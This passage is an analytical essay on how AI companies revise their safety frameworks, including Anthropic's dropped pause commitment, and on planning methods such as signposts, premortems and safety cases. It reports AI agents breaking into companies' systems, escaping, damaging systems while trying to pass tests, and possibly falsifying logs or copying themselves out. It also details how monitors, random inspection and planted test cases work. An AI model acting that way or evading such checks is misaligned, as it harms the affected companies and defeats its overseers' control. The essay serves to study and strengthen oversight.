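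Frequent revision did not keep the list of hazards complete. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological risks and the earlier references to hacking, without explaining why. Hacking had been a subject of "active assessment", not a formal category. Five versions improved the definitions of the listed dangers but did not restore hacking, and version 3.4 still had no threshold for it when Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three companies' systems. Anthropic stresses that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, and the threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same ground.

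### The end of the pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop developing and releasing more dangerous models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The first version made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise and moved the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

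Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. Let a be the risk from the careful company's model, b the risk from a rival's model doing the same work, and m the share of that work that moves to the rival during a pause. The pause reduces the total risk only if

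a > m × b

If the rival's model is three times as dangerous, the pause does more harm than good once more than a third of the work moves to the rival. Nobody knows how much more dangerous the rival's model would be or how much work would move, and this calculation leaves out the lost safety research and any effect of the pause on what rivals and governments do.

A second argument, about honesty, is that the old policy gave a company a reason to find that a threshold had not been crossed, because declaring it crossed could bring enormous costs or force the company to stop. GovAI adds that Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. Under the old policy, it could have kept a promise it did not expect to honour, or used the exception and argued each time that its model added little danger. GovAI prefers openly changing the policy to either, and notes that Anthropic kept all its existing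 safeguards and added reports on risks from some internal models.

The critics can accept that competition is a real problem and still object. A promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is against the company's interests, because otherwise the company would pause without one. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it concedes that the situation it fears, in which its own pause would let less careful developers take over, "has not yet arisen". On this view, it gave up the commitment before anything had tested it, as the models were becoming more dangerous.

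In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the revision broke promises that many people had counted on "when making important decisions". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct that impression. GovAI also makes the best argument for the value of an actual pause, which is that pausing would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would not have the same effect.

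Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads its rivals, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety. Judging either condition requires knowledge of other companies' models that Anthropic will often lack. The promises also apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so the promises may soon matter.

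The argument about competition justifies refusing to promise an indefinite pause regardless of what rivals do, but it is a less convincing reason to give up every binding limit. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a few weeks when a safeguard fails its tests, since a short delay moves little work to rivals. GovAI suggests other promises that would be a small burden, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

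### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company's filters against misuse were not good enough for them (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and others). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that researchers had six more weeks to improve the safeguards and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it planned to try waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors.

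The limit on employees matters because several companies had overlooked internal use. The delay also weakens the claim that slowing down alone would harm a company too much, but only for short delays. This one lasted six weeks, while the old policy might have required an open-ended stop.

Supporters of the February change can say that Anthropic acted responsibly without a binding promise. Critics can answer that the company alone decided when to stop and will decide when its filters are good enough. Both points are fair, because a voluntary delay protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but nobody outside the company can be sure it will delay again.

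In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down enough to develop it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. GovAI had criticized Anthropic in the spring for not pushing hard enough for regulation, given Anthropic's own view that no company could solve the problem alone. The essay partly answers that criticism.

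### Telling a correction from a relaxation

Some changes that loosen a rule are corrections. The old ash rule was too strict for thin ash, and South Korea's normal licensing was too slow for an epidemic. It is therefore not enough to ask whether a rule has become weaker. Four questions help to separate a correction from a relaxation that merely makes life easier for whoever has to follow the rule:

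1. Did evidence about the hazard prompt the change?
2. Does the change add protection anywhere?
3. Who reviewed it, and could they have stopped it?
4. Would the organization have made the same change if it had been costly?

| Change | Evidence about the hazard | Added protection | Reviewers | Cost to those who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash limit, 2010 | Some, from engine makers and test flights | Inspections and reports | An independent regulator | Negative: it ended large losses |
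| OpenAI's controls, August 2026 | Strong | Yes | Mostly the company itself | High |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders, May 2025 | An argument, but no new evidence cited | None | The company and its board | Negative: it narrowed what security staff had to stop |
| End of Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Mostly about competitors | Risk reports and public goals | The company and its board | Negative: it removed a possible large cost |
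| Anthropic's new-weapons threshold, May 2026 | An argument about the likeliest route to harm | None evident | The company and its board | Probably negative |

The May 2025 change is a useful test because it was so small. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it activated that standard. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. This may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the stricter wording. Readers should want more evidence for a change made just before the company had to meet the standard.

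The February rewrite also added a good deal of reporting, but a report lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. The new safety goals can do more. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October, nearly three months early, it met a goal to match or exceed its bug-bounty participants at finding ways past its weapons filters. The company keeps old goals on a public page and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has kept to this.

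OpenAI has set conditions for a similar case. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions address the first question fairly well but do little to address the third, because OpenAI itself would do the confirming and checking.

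The question about cost is the hardest to answer but often the most informative. Suppose a company would make a convenient change 90% of the time if the evidence justified it, and 60% of the time if it did not. Someone who started at even odds and then saw the company make the change would put the chance that it was justified at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Now suppose the change is expensive, and the company would make it 50% of the time if the evidence justified it but only 2% of the time otherwise. The chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. A convenient change may be just as correct as an expensive one, but outsiders learn very little from the company's decision to make it, so they have to rely on the published evidence and on reviewers.

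Expensive changes can also benefit the company that makes them. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes respond well to these practices too. These benefits can offset part of what a company loses by pausing. Amodei wants this, because it gives rivals a reason to copy the practice, but it also makes a pause somewhat weaker evidence of how dangerous Anthropic believes its models are.

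## Building plans that show when their assumptions have failed

A company that writes down in advance what evidence would change its rules has less room to change them for convenience, and its staff know what to look for. Planners in defence, nuclear power and public health have developed several methods, some for noticing when an assumption has failed and others for making a plan depend on fewer assumptions.

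### Assumption-based planning

The research organization RAND developed one method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Army planners had been projecting current trends up to 30 years ahead, which works poorly when the main enemy is collapsing. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from an existing plan and take it through five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the load-bearing ones.
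2. Find the ones that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
3. Give each of these a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Choose "shaping" actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose "hedging" actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails anyway.

In the river town, one load-bearing assumption is that the gauge at the bridge measures all the water heading for the town. A proposal to dig a canal that joins the river below the bridge would be a signpost. The town could object to the canal (shaping) or install a second gauge (hedging).

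Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to list. Dewar and colleagues looked for real choices in the Army's plans and asked what would have to be true of the world for each choice to be right. A promise to train high-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army would choose the opposite, but a decision to stress attack over defence is more informative. They found 23 assumptions in one Army concept, eight of them unstated. By the same test, a reader learns almost nothing about an AI company's hazard model from a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, but a good deal from Google's decision to require misuse safeguards only for external deployment.

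To find out what might change, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible without making them predict anything. All the experts worked at RAND, though, and nearly half were serving officers, so they may have shared many blind spots.

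Signposts often fail because they are ambiguous. A rival demonstrating a weapon that defeats American missiles would be a fairly clear signpost. But the researchers found no single event that would show the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, because one mission would prove little and even several could be exceptions.

A signpost is also useless if it appears too late. Let L be the time between the warning and the failure, and A the time an action needs to take effect. Planners can safely wait for the signpost only if

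L > A

Planners who expect no warning can wait to act only if acting would still help after the assumption has failed. A town that needs six months to install a gauge can wait to start while the county spends two years digging a canal. OpenAI did not have time to wait in July 2026, because its agents escaped within days and the wider monitoring took weeks to build.

In one example from the RAND study, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would pay off only if prices stayed high. European countries informally limited Soviet gas to 35% of their market, and Shell's planners asked what might end that limit. They named reformers to watch, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged by cutting the platform's cost and not buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves at half the earlier price.

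This is a single success, selected afterwards, and the account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios. It also concerns a related method, not the five steps. Dewar and colleagues accept that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time cannot either without a rival plan for comparison. They judge their method by whether planners find it useful, and report that Army planners did. That is weak evidence, since people can like a method that doesn't improve their plans.

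### Preparing for the consequence, whatever the cause

American nuclear plants took a different approach after Fukushima. In March 2012 the NRC ordered them to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, at every reactor on a site at once, after an external event worse than the plants were designed to withstand. A crew would first rely on installed batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. Heavier equipment would follow from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to deliver it to any plant within 24 hours.

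Engineers planning this way need to know how long the installed equipment can keep the fuel cool and how long a crew takes to connect the replacements, but not whether a flood, an earthquake or a storm cut the power. If the batteries last eight hours and the crew needs six, the plan works for any cause that doesn't change either figure. At Fukushima, the batteries in three units failed within about 15 minutes, so a crew that needed six hours would have been far too late to keep the instruments working.

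Planners also have to make assumptions about the cause when they decide where to keep the equipment, because a portable generator won't help if the same flood disables both it and the permanent one. In January 2019, the NRC's commissioners voted 3–2 to drop from the permanent rule a general requirement to protect the equipment against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes, and left those hazards to plant-by-plant reviews. The portable equipment clearly adds protection, but no American plant has had an accident that tested the whole arrangement.

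AI companies can prepare for consequences too. Being able to stop a model, cancel its credentials and restore clean systems helps against a thief, a malicious employee or an agent acting on its own. It helps much less once the harm has spread outside the company, for example after someone has read instructions for a weapon. It also doesn't help against slow sabotage that nobody notices, because someone has to know when to take these steps.

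### British reforms and Exercise Pegasus

The strategy that replaced Britain's influenza plan in March 2026 is broader than a plan for one disease but narrower than a plan for any emergency. The UK government (2026) promises response plans for five main routes of transmission, including the respiratory route, insects, and contaminated food or water. Planning by route makes sense because the route determines which measures can work. For example, controlling mosquitoes may stop a disease they carry, but it won't stop one that spreads by coughing.

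Planning by route of transmission would not by itself have prevented the mistake of 2011, since influenza and COVID-19 are both respiratory. A respiratory plan also has to allow for a range of parameter values, especially for the share of transmission that happens before people feel ill. Unlike the old strategy, the new one includes contact tracing that officials can expand and testing that could reach the whole population. National Health Executive reports that the government will also draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" so that ministers have legal options ready for different pathogens.

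Much of this is planned but not yet done. The government describes the document as a strategy for building readiness by 2030, not a plan for responding to a pandemic. It had tested a draft respiratory plan and intended to start adapting it to the other four routes in 2026.

That test was Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people from all four UK nations. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), its three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025 covered a pandemic's emergence, containment and mitigation. Exercise Cygnus had skipped the containment phase. Pegasus simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis.

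The main finding published so far from Pegasus is that participants needed clearer decision-making roles and guidance, especially in local areas. *Pandemic pandemonium*, published in The MJ before Pegasus began, reported that local emergency planners had complained of inconsistent guidance after a rehearsal called Exercise Solaris. The Pegasus finding concerns how well people could carry out the plan, and does not show whether the plan was designed for the right hazard.

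The government promised a full report for winter 2026, so the strategy came out months before the complete findings. A minister told the House of Lords in January that the strategy would incorporate interim findings and that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a national exercise at least every three years, running from the first outbreak through multiple waves over several years. A good test of the reforms will be whether each lesson from Pegasus gets an owner and a deadline, which the 12 actions from Exercise Alice did not.

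### Looking for hazards nobody has listed

Most AI companies scored near zero on commitments to search for unknown risks, although such searches can be simple. In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the technique in 2010 on 178 people assessing a plan for an H1N1 influenza epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than the alternatives did, including simply listing the plan's weaknesses. The experiment did not show that premortems prevent disasters, and lowering confidence helps only if people were overconfident.

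A company can also search its own records without deciding beforehand what counts as suspicious. thezvi suggests that automated monitors should flag anything they cannot explain, and that every output should have a small chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. Suppose a company inspects one output in 1,000 at random. If models do something strange in 5,000 outputs, the chance that an inspector sees at least one case is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If they do it in only ten, the chance is about 1%. Random inspection is therefore good at finding common behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but is likely to miss a single catastrophic act.

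Incident records can even give a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. A statistical method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before:

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

If an industry has recorded 20 incidents and six were each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6/20, or 30%. A safety team with that record should not be confident that its list of hazards is complete. The estimate assumes that the next incident will come from the same mix of hazards as the earlier ones, but a catastrophe may differ from small incidents. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds.

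### Safety arguments that state what would defeat them

A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. Just as a plan can list signposts, a good safety case also names its defeaters, which are findings that would make a claim false or its evidence inadequate.

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains much of this structure in its treatment of misaligned models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm into three parts:

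total = harm by listed routes + harm by unlisted routes + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic's central claim about the listed routes is that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It has seen no severe misalignment in earlier models, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed any. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert abilities, so reviewers know which assumption to check first.

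Claim 7 in the report, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers the unlisted routes. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the support for it is essentially that Anthropic thought carefully, that these eight routes are the ones it could come up with, and that it has a strong case for why each is unlikely or why it would catch the problem in time. But a strong case about the eight listed routes is not evidence about a ninth. To use invented figures, if the listed routes carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the unlisted ones 1 in 1,000, about 99% of the combined risk would come from the unlisted routes, where the support is weakest. Better analysis of the eight routes could not rule those figures out.

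thezvi notes that Anthropic also uses Claim 7 to argue that it would catch a model that had copied itself out of the company's systems or was running secretly inside them. Anthropic's reasoning about some of the listed routes therefore depends on the claim as well.

Anthropic's first report of this kind, published in 2025 and reviewed by METR (2025), listed nine routes. The August list omits one of them, leaks that sabotage the developer, and the other eight are nearly the same. In August, Anthropic discussed the Hugging Face attack and said it had become less confident in one of its arguments, but it did not add a route for damage that agents cause incidentally while trying to pass a test.

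Anthropic could test Claim 7 by freezing the list on a set date and checking it against every serious incident that any AI company discloses afterwards. It could also ask outsiders to write their own lists before seeing Anthropic's. It could state beforehand that the claim fails if one serious incident occurs by an unlisted route, or if several outsiders independently name the same plausible route that the list omits.

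Writing such an argument takes a lot of work. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic spent six months on the 2025 report and gathered information from hundreds of people. According to Bowman, working on a real model exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. This is useful evidence that writing the argument teaches a company something, but Bowman works at Anthropic, and the account does not show that the report's conclusions were right.

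### One sentence from a framework, worked through

One of Anthropic's planned safeguards combines these methods. In its policy, quoted by thezvi, the company promised to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities" and to have AI analyse them for security threats, dangerous behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. Anthropic planned to complete this by the time its models reached the threshold for automated AI research.

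The six assumptions below are load-bearing. The sentence also assumes that storage will stay cheap, but that assumption isn't load-bearing, because Anthropic could pay more. The owners, dates and numbers are illustrative, not Anthropic's own.

| Assumption | Signpost | Owner | Review date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic knows everywhere its models run | Computing records show a model at work where the logs show nothing | Head of infrastructure | 15 January 2027, then monthly | Stop the unlogged work; give computing power only to jobs that keep logs |
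| Staff can tell in advance which activities are "critical" | An incident at any AI company starts in work that Anthropic classes as non-critical | Responsible Scaling Officer | 1 February 2027, and within a week of any such incident | Log all work of that kind, then reconsider the classes |
| Models cannot falsify the logs | Two separately stored copies disagree | Head of security | 15 January 2027, then weekly | Pause the agents involved; investigate from a copy that nobody can edit |
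| The AI that reads the logs recognises trouble | It misses three or more of 20 planted cases | Head of monitoring | 1 February 2027, then monthly | Add a different model and human readers; restrict the riskiest agents |
| Staff can act on an alert in time | In a surprise drill, they need more than 30 minutes to stop an agent | Head of incident response | 1 March 2027, then quarterly | Make the stop automatic for that kind of work |
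| The danger arises in Anthropic's own development work | An outside tester or contractor uses a model with weakened safeguards | Head of external access | 15 January 2027, and before each new contract | Require equivalent logs as a condition of access |

The threshold of three missed cases is a compromise between false alarms and undetected failures. A monitor that misses 5% of real trouble will miss at least three of 20 planted cases about 8% of the time, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. A monitor that misses 20% will trigger the signpost about 79% of the time. If the threshold were one missed case, the better monitor would fail in almost two months out of three, and staff would soon stop taking the result seriously.

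Under the timing rule, some actions cannot wait. An agent that falsifies its logs may give no warning, and an investigator cannot recreate a record that no longer exists, so Anthropic would need the uneditable copy from the start. Anthropic can wait for a bad test result before adding human readers, if trained people are available. Outside testers have already used Anthropic's models with weakened safeguards, so the last signpost in the table has already appeared and its action is due now.

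Checking computing records might have caught Anthropic's contractor gap within weeks instead of eleven months, because heavy model use was producing no safety records. But a signpost is easy to write after the failure has happened, and most of the rows come from the events of 2026.

### Objections

A plan meant to cover any emergency often fails to prepare people for a particular one, because a promise to stay "flexible" doesn't assign anyone a task. The American nuclear plants avoided this problem by specifying a function, such as cooling the fuel, and then working out the pumps, connections and hours it required. A British promise to test the whole population also needs a number of tests per day and a date, so that an exercise can measure whether the plan would meet them.

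Another objection, which the worked table illustrates, is that planners choose signposts with the same limited imagination they brought to the plan. Assumption-based planning partly avoids this because planners don't have to guess what will make an assumption fail. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the Army's assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could fail if the Soviet threat disappeared, the Europeans asked the troops to leave, or American voters demanded their return. Few people would have thought the end of the Soviet threat was the most likely cause, yet any of the three was enough to mark the assumption as vulnerable. A hedge against withdrawal would have been useful in every case.

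People from outside a team can help it find hazards it has missed. A METR staff member who tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two exercises about a fictional bird-flu outbreak, with 22 and 19 experts. Biomedical and social scientists first worked separately and disagreed about how urgent the situation was and what the worst case looked like. In mixed groups, they noticed things the others had missed, especially about closing schools. The study supports mixing experts, but the groups were small and it did not test whether their final advice was better. Some hazards will go unnoticed by every group, which is a good reason to have an emergency stop as well as a list of known hazards.

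Constant revision may also weaken a commitment. thezvi expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks the bar for changing rules should be much higher, "especially in response to a pending event". A plan with signposts can address part of this concern, because the company agrees on the action before the event and honours its commitment by carrying it out. A company could also let any owner tighten a safeguard at once but allow loosening only on a scheduled date, after an outside review.

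Automatic consequences can make people less honest about what they find. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, thinks it helps that the company's risk reports cannot block a release by themselves, because their writers then have less reason to slant the results. thezvi accepts the point but asks whether anything else would stop a dangerous release. The table's automatic restrictions create the same problem for honesty, because a head of monitoring who must restrict the company's best agents after three missed cases has a reason to plant easy ones. Someone else should therefore choose the cases, preferably an outsider whose work does not depend on those agents.
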